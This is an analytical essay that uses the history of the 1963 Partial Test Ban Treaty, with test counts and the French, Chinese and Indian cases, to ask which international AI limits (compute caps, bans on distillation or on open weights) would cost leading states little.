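McCone was discussing a ban on all tests, under which the only tests left would be those too small for monitors to detect. The treaty Kennedy signed allowed the United States to keep improving its lighter warheads underground, which answers part of McCone's complaint. The Soviet lead in very large bombs remained. McCone and McNamara agreed that this lead existed but disagreed about how much it mattered.

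McCone also pointed out that the United States had not yet put the results of its latest tests to use. Designers could use them to build warheads with three to five times the yield of existing ones at the same weight. A state can therefore give up a method for a while with little loss, even without a substitute, if it has just used the method heavily and still has results to exploit. Both superpowers were in that position after the record testing of 1962.

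### The test record

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives yearly counts for each country. Its atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US atmospheric | US underground | Soviet atmospheric | Soviet underground | British atmospheric | British underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
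| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
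| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1971 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1973 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| 1975 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The American underground test listed for 1955 was a one-kiloton demolition charge buried only 67 feet down, far too shallow for the ground to contain the explosion. The four American atmospheric tests listed for 1963 were surface experiments, held jointly with Britain, to see how plutonium would spread if a weapon's ordinary explosives went off in an accident. They produced no nuclear yield.

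### The United States

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, count 116 underground tests in the American programme before the treaty was signed, two of them British. The United States held its last atmospheric weapons test on 4 November 1962, nine months before the signing, so it was already following the treaty's rules when it agreed to them.

Norris and Cochran attribute the rush of tests in 1962 and early 1963 to the expected halt in atmospheric, underwater and space testing. But many of those tests were underground, which a partial ban would still allow. The rush makes more sense if officials also feared a comprehensive ban, which was still Kennedy's first choice.

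For larger American warheads, underground testing was a less complete substitute. The United States later held its higher-yield Nevada tests at Pahute Mesa, in the north-west of the test site. The Atomic Energy Commission signed the agreement to use this land on 1 November 1963, three weeks after the treaty took effect. Underground tests also averaged less than 50 kilotons over the whole American programme, compared with about 660 for atmospheric and underwater tests, by Norris and Cochran's figures.

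Smaller tests suited the weapons the Pentagon wanted. In his 1961 letter McNamara had asked for light warheads that one missile could carry in clusters to get through Soviet defences. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 with three warheads that could each strike a different target, and the Poseidon submarine missile followed in 1971 with ten or more. American designers used underground tests to develop the warheads for both missiles and, later, for the Trident.

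American designers even developed a large warhead for missile defence, which Teller had told the Senate the treaty would obstruct. On 6 November 1971 the United States tested the warhead for Spartan, an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads with X-rays above the atmosphere. The test, Cannikin, had a yield of just under five megatons and took place in a shaft nearly 6,000 feet deep on Amchitka Island, Alaska. Under the treaty, the designers still could not study blackout in the open air. The army ran the finished defence system for only a few months, in 1975 and 1976.

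It is fair to say that the United States no longer needed atmospheric tests for the light warheads its strategy relied on. Such tests would still have been useful for studying blackout and the survival of its silos. The United States also gave up any chance of matching the largest Soviet bombs, but McNamara had decided it could do without bombs that large.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had conducted two underground tests when it signed the treaty, compared with 114 by the United States. Fedchenko's Soviet count agrees with the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, which draws on the official Russian list.

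The Soviet Union was slow to start testing underground, according to Adushkin and Leith. Its scientists began preparing in 1957 by setting off buried charges of ordinary explosives, of up to 1,000 tons, to learn how the effects changed with size and depth. In June 1961 they exploded 600 tons of TNT in a tunnel at Degelen Mountain, in Kazakhstan. After studying the results, they set off a 1.2-kiloton nuclear device in a neighbouring tunnel on 11 October 1961, four years after the Rainier test. The explosion damaged the rock less than they expected, and the mountain contained it fully. They appear to have first exposed military equipment to radiation from an underground explosion in their second test, in 1962. By then they had learned to contain a small test, but had hardly begun using underground tests to improve warheads.

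The Soviets then held no tests from late December 1962 until 15 March 1964. Adushkin and Leith attribute the pause to preparations for the treaty and the move underground. That may not explain the first half of 1963, since Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial ban only in July. But the months after the signing do look like the delay you would expect from a country without a working substitute for atmospheric tests. From 1964 to 1966 the Soviets carried out 41 underground tests and the Americans 131. The yearly totals became roughly equal only in 1971.

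Soviet underground tests were also small. The seven in 1964 at Semipalatinsk, the main test site, had a combined yield of about 90 kilotons. All the underground tests there from 1964 to 1989 added up to less than 11 megatons, about a fifth of the yield of a single bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in October 1961. The largest Soviet underground tests took place on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but none came close to the 1961 bomb's yield.

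Underground testing worked in the long run. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, 230 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk were for improving weapons and 34 were for studying their effects. The official list does not name the weapons. But every Soviet test after 1962 was underground, so designers could use only underground tests when they were finishing the warheads for the R-36M, a heavy missile that entered service in the mid-1970s and could carry several warheads.

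The claim that the leaders already had a substitute is therefore wrong for the Soviet Union in 1963. The worked example assumed that a leader would lose little by moving underground, but the Soviet Union probably stood to lose a lot. A better explanation is that the Soviets could stop testing in the atmosphere because they had just learned so much from it. They carried out 136 atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, more than three-fifths of all the atmospheric tests they ever held, and the treaty prevented the United States from catching up in very large bombs by testing. McCone's memorandum shows that at least one senior American thought that lead was worth having.

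### Britain

Britain held its last atmospheric test in 1958, five years before the treaty. By August 1963 it had tested underground twice, both times in 1962 at the American site in Nevada. It carried out three more underground tests there in 1964 and 1965, then stopped until 1974. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* describes this pause as a unilateral moratorium. Britain resumed testing in Nevada to develop Chevaline, an upgrade that helped its Polaris missiles get past Soviet defences.

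Britain had stopped relying on atmospheric tests more completely than either superpower. But it had no underground test site of its own and needed American permission for every test. It also depended on American information about weapon design.

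## Whether the states behind accepted the ban once they had caught up

Britain could give up open-air testing because the United States supplied it with designs and a place to test. France and China had no such ally, and both tested in the atmosphere after refusing to join the 1963 treaty. If states accept a limit only when they can do without what it bans, each should have stopped once it had a workable substitute, and not before. That timing is necessary for the explanation to hold but would not prove it, because other countries were also pressing both governments to stop.

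### France returns to the open air

France already had an imperfect substitute for atmospheric testing when it rejected the treaty. From November 1961 to early 1966 it tested only in tunnels in the Sahara, so for almost three years it complied with the treaty without signing it. Then it moved to French Polynesia and resumed atmospheric testing. It tested there in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, according to the International Court of Justice (1974), mainly at Mururoa, an atoll some 6,000 kilometres east of Australia.

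France went back to atmospheric testing mainly because it still needed a hydrogen bomb and lighter warheads, and its crews could not yet test underground in the Pacific atolls. Its first hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1968, yielded 2.6 megatons, and France continued atmospheric tests for another six years.

### Australia and New Zealand go to court

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests at Mururoa. Australia argued that the tests were unlawful and dropped fallout on its territory. France replied that the amount was negligible, denied that the court had jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. On 22 June the court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued. New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister aboard to the waters off Mururoa. France tested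 anyway, in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974.

Just before the 1974 series of atmospheric tests, the French president's office announced that France would soon be "in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions". In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said that these atmospheric tests would be the last. Australia's attorney-general objected, telling the Australian Senate that being ready to test underground was different from promising never to test in the atmosphere again. A French note to New Zealand had said only that the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".

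In December 1974 the judges decided, by nine votes to six, that Australia had already got what it wanted. They reasoned that a public statement can bind a state that intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. They found that intention in the French statements taken together. France therefore had a legal duty to stop atmospheric testing, though it had not joined the treaty and did not have the treaty's right to withdraw on three months' notice. The ruling did not cover underground tests, and the court refused when New Zealand tried to reopen the case over them in 1995.

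### Readiness or pressure

French officials gave technical progress as their reason for the change. The foreign minister told the United Nations in September 1974 that French nuclear technology had reached a stage at which testing could continue underground. In the statements that the court quoted, officials did not mention the lawsuit or the protests, but this omission proves little because a government has reasons not to admit that it gave way. France's two test series after the court's order are better evidence, because they suggest that a legal ruling could not stop the tests before the testers were ready.

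France stopped testing in the atmosphere once it was ready to test underground, but it probably developed that substitute because of pressure over fallout. Drilling deep shafts in an atoll is slower and more expensive than hanging a bomb from a balloon, and France would have had little reason to do it if nobody had objected to the fallout. Giscard took office only twelve days before the first announcement, so the preparations must have begun under his predecessor, as opposition in the Pacific was growing. Higuchi similarly thinks that protest against fallout in the 1950s helped push the superpowers to test underground.

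The United States may also have helped France move its tests underground. In the early 1970s, after de Gaulle had left office, it secretly began giving technical assistance to the French weapons programme, though it is unclear how much this contributed to the move. France had by then built its own nuclear force, so accepting American help no longer meant depending on it for the bomb.

### China takes longer

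China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test and fourteen months before France did. It held its first underground test in September 1969 but kept testing in the atmosphere for another eleven years, which suggests that the ability to test underground was not enough to make it stop. It did not hold a second underground test until 1975, and in 1976 it set off its largest bomb, of about four megatons, in the atmosphere. Its last atmospheric test took place on 16 October 1980. In March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang promised that China would hold no more atmospheric tests.

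No country took China to court over its atmospheric tests. After 1974 China was the only country still testing in the atmosphere, which may have embarrassed a government that was opening up to the West. But the long delay between its last atmospheric test and its promise to stop suggests that Chinese leaders made the promise when they no longer had to give anything up.

| State | First test | First hydrogen bomb test | First deep underground test | Last atmospheric test | Promise to stop |
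|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 1957 | 1962 | 1963 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 1962 | 1958 | 1963 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 1961 | 1974 | 1974 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 1969 | 1980 | 1986 |

All five states tested a hydrogen bomb before they stopped testing in the atmosphere. None made a lasting promise to stop until its last atmospheric test series had begun. Five cases is a small sample, but they fit the claim that states accept a limit when they can do without what it bans.

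However, France in 1974 and China in 1980 had not fully caught up. Both had far fewer weapons than the superpowers and far less variety. They stopped open-air testing once they had learned what they wanted from it, and they could learn that without matching the superpowers. Both came to follow the treaty's main rule, but neither has joined the treaty.

Published counts of French and Chinese tests differ. The usual totals are 210 for France, including 50 in the atmosphere, and 45 for China, including 22 or 23 in the atmosphere. Some lists leave out safety experiments, which check that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. France held five of these in the open air in the Pacific. Compilers may also disagree about whether to include a device that failed. Bombs exploded together also cause confusion. A rule that the superpowers later adopted for underground tests counts explosions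 as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometres across. These differences do not change the dates in the table.

### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974, while France was holding its last series of atmospheric tests, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits their underground tests to 150 kilotons. The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976, and the United States used the interval to hold several tests well above it.

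This limit fits the theory that states sign treaties that require little of them. The Americans mostly wanted small warheads by then, and they could still test larger ones in part or at reduced yield. Only the two superpowers were parties, so no state that was behind had to decide whether to accept the limit.

A limit that constrains the leaders very little can still stall if they cannot agree on how to check it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years to enter into force. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as stuck in the Senate during Ronald Reagan's presidency amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Part of the problem was that the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal abroad than an American one of the same yield. Analysts who judged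 Soviet tests by the Nevada scale therefore overestimated their yields. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

### Last tests before a comprehensive ban

The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Protests in Kazakhstan had helped to close the main Soviet test site. In the United States, Congress imposed a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush had opposed, and the weapons laboratories built most of their tools for working without tests after it began. The leaders therefore stopped underground testing before they had a full substitute for it, which counts against the claim that states accept limits only when they are ready for them.

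Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. At first Britain and France wanted exceptions for some safety tests, Russia wanted one for explosions equal to ten tons of TNT, and China wanted one for explosions for peaceful purposes. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, after a panel of scientists reported that very small tests would do little to keep American weapons reliable.

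States without nuclear weapons had some leverage in these talks. They had promised not to acquire such weapons in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the treaty's members had to decide at a conference in May 1995 whether to extend it. They made it permanent, and the nuclear powers agreed to finish a comprehensive test ban by the end of 1996. China held a nuclear test four days after the conference ended.

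France broke its own three-year moratorium in September 1995. President Jacques Chirac wanted to complete work on a new submarine warhead and gather data for computer simulations. He had announced eight tests but stopped after six, in January 1996. Protests around the world and sanctions by several countries may have prevented the other two. France signed the comprehensive treaty in September 1996 and ratified it in 1998.

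China tested for the last time on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium from the following day. In a statement that Sha (1996) sent to the conference in *Letter Dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*, the government called the decision a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons, and said China had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". Those states had been making such appeals for decades, so the appeals can't explain the timing. The approaching end of negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the completion of China's test series explain it much better. China signed the treaty in September but has not ratified it.

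### India's objection

India had called for an end to testing since 1954, but in 1996 it refused to sign the comprehensive test ban. Its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, told the disarmament conference that January that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground and that the new treaty must not drive it into laboratories. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), she wanted no loophole for developing weapons, whether the work was "explosive based or non-explosive based".

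Ghose had three kinds of work in mind. Computer simulations predict how a weapon will behave, using data from earlier tests. Subcritical experiments compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Powerful lasers can make tiny pellets of fuel undergo fusion, the process that powers a hydrogen bomb. To check its computer models, the United States had data from more than a thousand tests, while India had data from one. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* explains that India wanted to remove the word "explosion" from the central ban so that it would also cover laboratory tests and simulations.

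In June Ghose announced that India would not sign. She said the draft was shaped more by the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament, as the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports. Iran's delegate made a similar complaint about simulations and subcritical tests. Critics had made the same charge in 1963, but about underground tests rather than computer simulations.

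John Holum, the head of the American disarmament agency, answered on 1 August in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). He argued that nobody could verify a ban on laboratory experiments or mathematical calculations. He also said that the American programme for maintaining existing weapons would not give the United States the means "to build new types of nuclear weapons". He denied that the nuclear powers had simply written the treaty to suit themselves, and listed American proposals that it left out, including one to let a state withdraw after ten years without citing its supreme interests and another to allow experiments with very small nuclear yields.

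Holum was right about verification, since inspectors have no practical way to find out what every weapons laboratory is calculating. His assurance about new weapons has only partly held up. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies judged that, with enough money and commitment, the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests. The country now plans to field a new submarine warhead, the W93, without explosive testing, relying on designs it tested before 1992. American designers have much less freedom than they had when they could test, but more than designers in a country with little test data would have, so India's complaint was partly justified.

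India had also changed its position. In 1994 it had asked for a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, but not on laboratory work. It demanded more after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was made permanent, because Indian leaders thought this gave five countries a lasting licence to keep nuclear weapons. By August it was also insisting on a timetable for eliminating those weapons, according to the United Nations (1996). Ghose had said in June that India could not accept restraints while neighbouring countries continued their weapons programmes. In May 1998 India tested again and then declared a moratorium, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. Like France and China, they promised restraint just after testing, but neither India nor Pakistan has signed the treaty.

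### A treaty that every holdout can block

The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, while the 1996 treaty needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors, including India. Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan wanted the nuclear-capable states on the list. Mexico's delegate, who was leading the talks on this clause, passed on a warning from campaigners that a single state could hold up the treaty for unrelated reasons.

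In the worked example, a state that is behind has a stronger reason to join if the leaders refuse to stop without it. The list of 44 looks like such a condition, but it put little pressure on India because the nuclear powers had already stopped testing and did not threaten to resume if India stayed out. India regarded the clause as an attack on its sovereignty and blocked consensus in Geneva. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that supporters then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, where India had no veto. The vote was 158 to 3, with Bhutan and Libya joining India against it, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

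### What happened to the spread of nuclear weapons

The 1963 treaty did not stop determined countries from building nuclear weapons. India joined at the start and still carried out its first nuclear test in May 1974, in a shaft a little over 100 metres deep. It called the test a peaceful explosion, but the treaty would have allowed an underground weapons test too. Macmillan had predicted this loophole in 1959. Pakistan, another member, also tested underground. So did North Korea, which never joined, in six tests between 2006 and 2017.

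Some countries hardly needed to test. A simple uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type can work without being tested, and South Africa secretly built six of them before giving them up. Israel, which like South Africa had joined the 1963 treaty, has never admitted to having nuclear weapons or testing one. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a small nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, but no government has confirmed it.

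The treaty seems to have affected how newcomers tested more than whether they tested. Apart from France and China, no country has openly tested in the atmosphere since 1963. To test underground, a newcomer had to dig a shaft and give up some measurements, which was a modest obstacle for a country that could already produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared by the 1970s. The 1963 treaty probably deserves little of the credit. American and Soviet allies could rely on the superpowers' weapons for protection, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspections of civilian nuclear plants. The 1963 treaty may have helped indirectly. It showed that the superpowers could agree on nuclear limits, and its sponsors promised in the preamble to seek an end to all tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats that promise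 in its preamble, and non-nuclear states held the nuclear leaders to it in 1995.

### Testing restraint in 2026

Clinton signed the comprehensive treaty with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Thirty years later, it is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. By October 2026, 188 states had signed, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect had not done so. Six of the nine have signed, including China, Russia and the United States, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

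The practice of not testing has lasted better than the treaty's legal progress would suggest. If bombs exploded together count as one test, there have been ten confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. No signatory is openly violating the treaty, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of an American group that campaigns for the ban.

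That restraint is now in doubt. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. In 2026 the American government alleged that China had conducted a very small test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data as inconclusive and says Trump has threatened to test "on an equal basis".

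The dispute resembles the one that prevented a comprehensive ban in 1963. Monitors have become much better at detecting explosions, but a tiny nuclear test can still be mistaken for an earthquake or a blast of ordinary explosives. The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such doubts, but only once it is in force. The Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime.

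Bethe's group argued in 1958 that a halt to testing favours whoever is ahead when it begins. By that reasoning, the United States has more to lose than China if testing resumes, because it has far more test data. The American government has threatened to test anyway because it suspects that others are cheating, and its lead in data and computers has not removed that suspicion.

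## Which AI limits would cost the leading states little

Critics of the 1963 treaty claimed that the negotiators chose which tests to ban because the leading states had a substitute for those tests and the states behind them did not. A treaty on AI could follow the same pattern. No treaty yet restricts the methods developers use to build AI, so there are no negotiators' papers to search for a motive. But we can still ask who could do without particular methods.

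Banning a method also does more good when the method itself causes the danger. Fallout came directly from open-air explosions, so the 1963 treaty reduced it even though weapons development continued underground.

The United States has the most advanced AI programme, followed by China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the lead at about six months and estimates that the next country would need a couple of years to catch up with those two. A limit that suited both the United States and China could therefore still be hard on third countries.

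Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 treaty only in a footnote. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with it but focuses on inspection, and Daley expects AI limits to run into similar disputes. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers writing about military AI have drawn on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms, and chemical and biological weapons. The idea that leaders might ban an AI method because they have outgrown it is an inference from the nuclear record, and neither Daley nor Scher and colleagues suggest it.

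### A cap on the largest training runs

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it does well on their data. They measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learns general patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They also need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, which makes them fairly easy to notice, so a cap on the computation in a single run is an obvious candidate for a treaty.

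If a treaty capped only the pre-training run, developers could still train the model further afterwards. In one common method, reinforcement learning, they give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, then adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised an experimental model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

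A more recent case is the Chinese start-up Moonshot, which released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The second model is a further-trained version of the first, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Kimi rose from 44 points to 55 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the time, 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. With three months of further work, Moonshot had gone from well behind the American leaders to level with them on this measure.

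The index does not show how much computation that took, but DeepSeek's models give a rough idea. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with further training. Even allowing for rounding, the further training accounted for less than half of R1's total. If a cap applied to each run separately, a developer could also repeat the further training, and ten runs just below the cap would add up to almost ten times the cap.

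A finished model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question. This is inference compute, and developers can increase it without changing a single parameter. When DeepSeek's researchers had their experimental model answer each competition question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score went from 71 to 86.7 per cent. The gain can be larger when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

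1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent

In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so its attempts are not independent. Daley still thinks inference compute can add "genuinely new capabilities" without a new training run.

Better algorithms would weaken a cap more gradually. According to a trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, a run at the cap would be worth more every year:

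equivalent training compute = cap × 3^(years since the cap began)

After a little over four years, a permitted run would match one that needs 100 times as much computation today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a cap but accept that such advances would soon make any fixed number out of date. Finke says that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amounts developers commonly use.

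These substitutes have limits. Inference compute helps most when someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. The threefold trend comes from years when developers were also running ever larger experiments, and a cap might slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Much like the United States in 1963, the leaders would have a good but incomplete substitute.

But they still need large training runs. Finke mentions plans to build gigawatt-scale data centres in as little as 12 months, and companies would not spend so much on computing power if they saw no point in further training on that scale. The United States had already stopped atmospheric tests when it signed the 1963 treaty, but there is no sign that American AI companies have stopped making their training runs larger.

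The claim about the states that are behind has less support. Moonshot and DeepSeek have shown that Chinese developers can use further training very well, and algorithms spread easily between countries. But inference compute requires chips, and American export restrictions have kept some of the most advanced technology out of China. A cap on training might therefore shift the competition to inference, where the United States has an advantage. But it would also stop American companies from using their extra chips for larger training runs, so it is hard to say which country would lose more.

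A large training run is also not dangerous in the way an open-air nuclear test was. Most of the feared harm comes from what the finished model can do, and a model that reached the same ability through further training or better algorithms would be just as dangerous. Daley accepts this, describing training compute as a warning indicator that governments can monitor for now, rather than a measure of capability.

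### A ban on distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The developer sends the other model many requests and uses its answers as training data. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) notes that the leading companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

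A treaty could ban distilling another company's model without permission. The leaders would lose very little, because they have the strongest models and could keep distilling their own. A ban on all distillation would hurt them much more, because they would lose an easy way to make models that are cheap to run.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained in early 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, summarises the complaints. The three companies said the distillation broke their terms of service, which forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. In the most detailed complaint, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

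The American government took up the complaint. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

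Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, who called them "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and of pursuing "a monopoly over computing power", and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. In 1963 China had also accused the leading nuclear states of protecting a monopoly.

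The two governments disagree less about distillation than this exchange suggests. The American advisory describes the technique as legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies object to companies taking a rival's capabilities without permission.

How much a ban would hurt China depends on how far its developers rely on the outputs of American models. The advisory, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of their strategy. But Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese companies somewhat and is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, because it can replace only part of the training process and Chinese researchers are inventive themselves.

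The Chinese commentator 佘 reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Moonshot attributes K3's progress to new designs for the model's internal structure and its training. He adds that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, which he considers a direct counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend on it. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected American models' outputs earlier or found a way round the new defences. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

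Among the limits that would require little sacrifice from the leading states, a ban on unauthorised distillation most resembles the 1963 treaty, if that treaty is read as an attempt to hold back China. The ban would do almost nothing about the most advanced models, because distillation mainly spreads abilities that another developer has already created, but it might reduce the number of developers who could build a dangerous model. American complaints about distillation have so far concerned contracts and national security, and are not a proposal for an international ban.

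### A ban on releasing open weights

A ban on open weights would not affect how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make money from their best models. They keep the weights, which are a model's learned parameters, private and sell access instead. The ban would apply to developers that release their weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index of many tests.

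| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

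Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The difference may be because some developers train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

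Chinese developers would lose more from a ban on releasing weights than the leading American ones, but they could also sell access instead. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before it released the weights, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and it could keep selling access under a ban. It would probably have a harder time winning foreign customers, since some would rather run a Chinese model on their own computers than send their data to a Chinese company.

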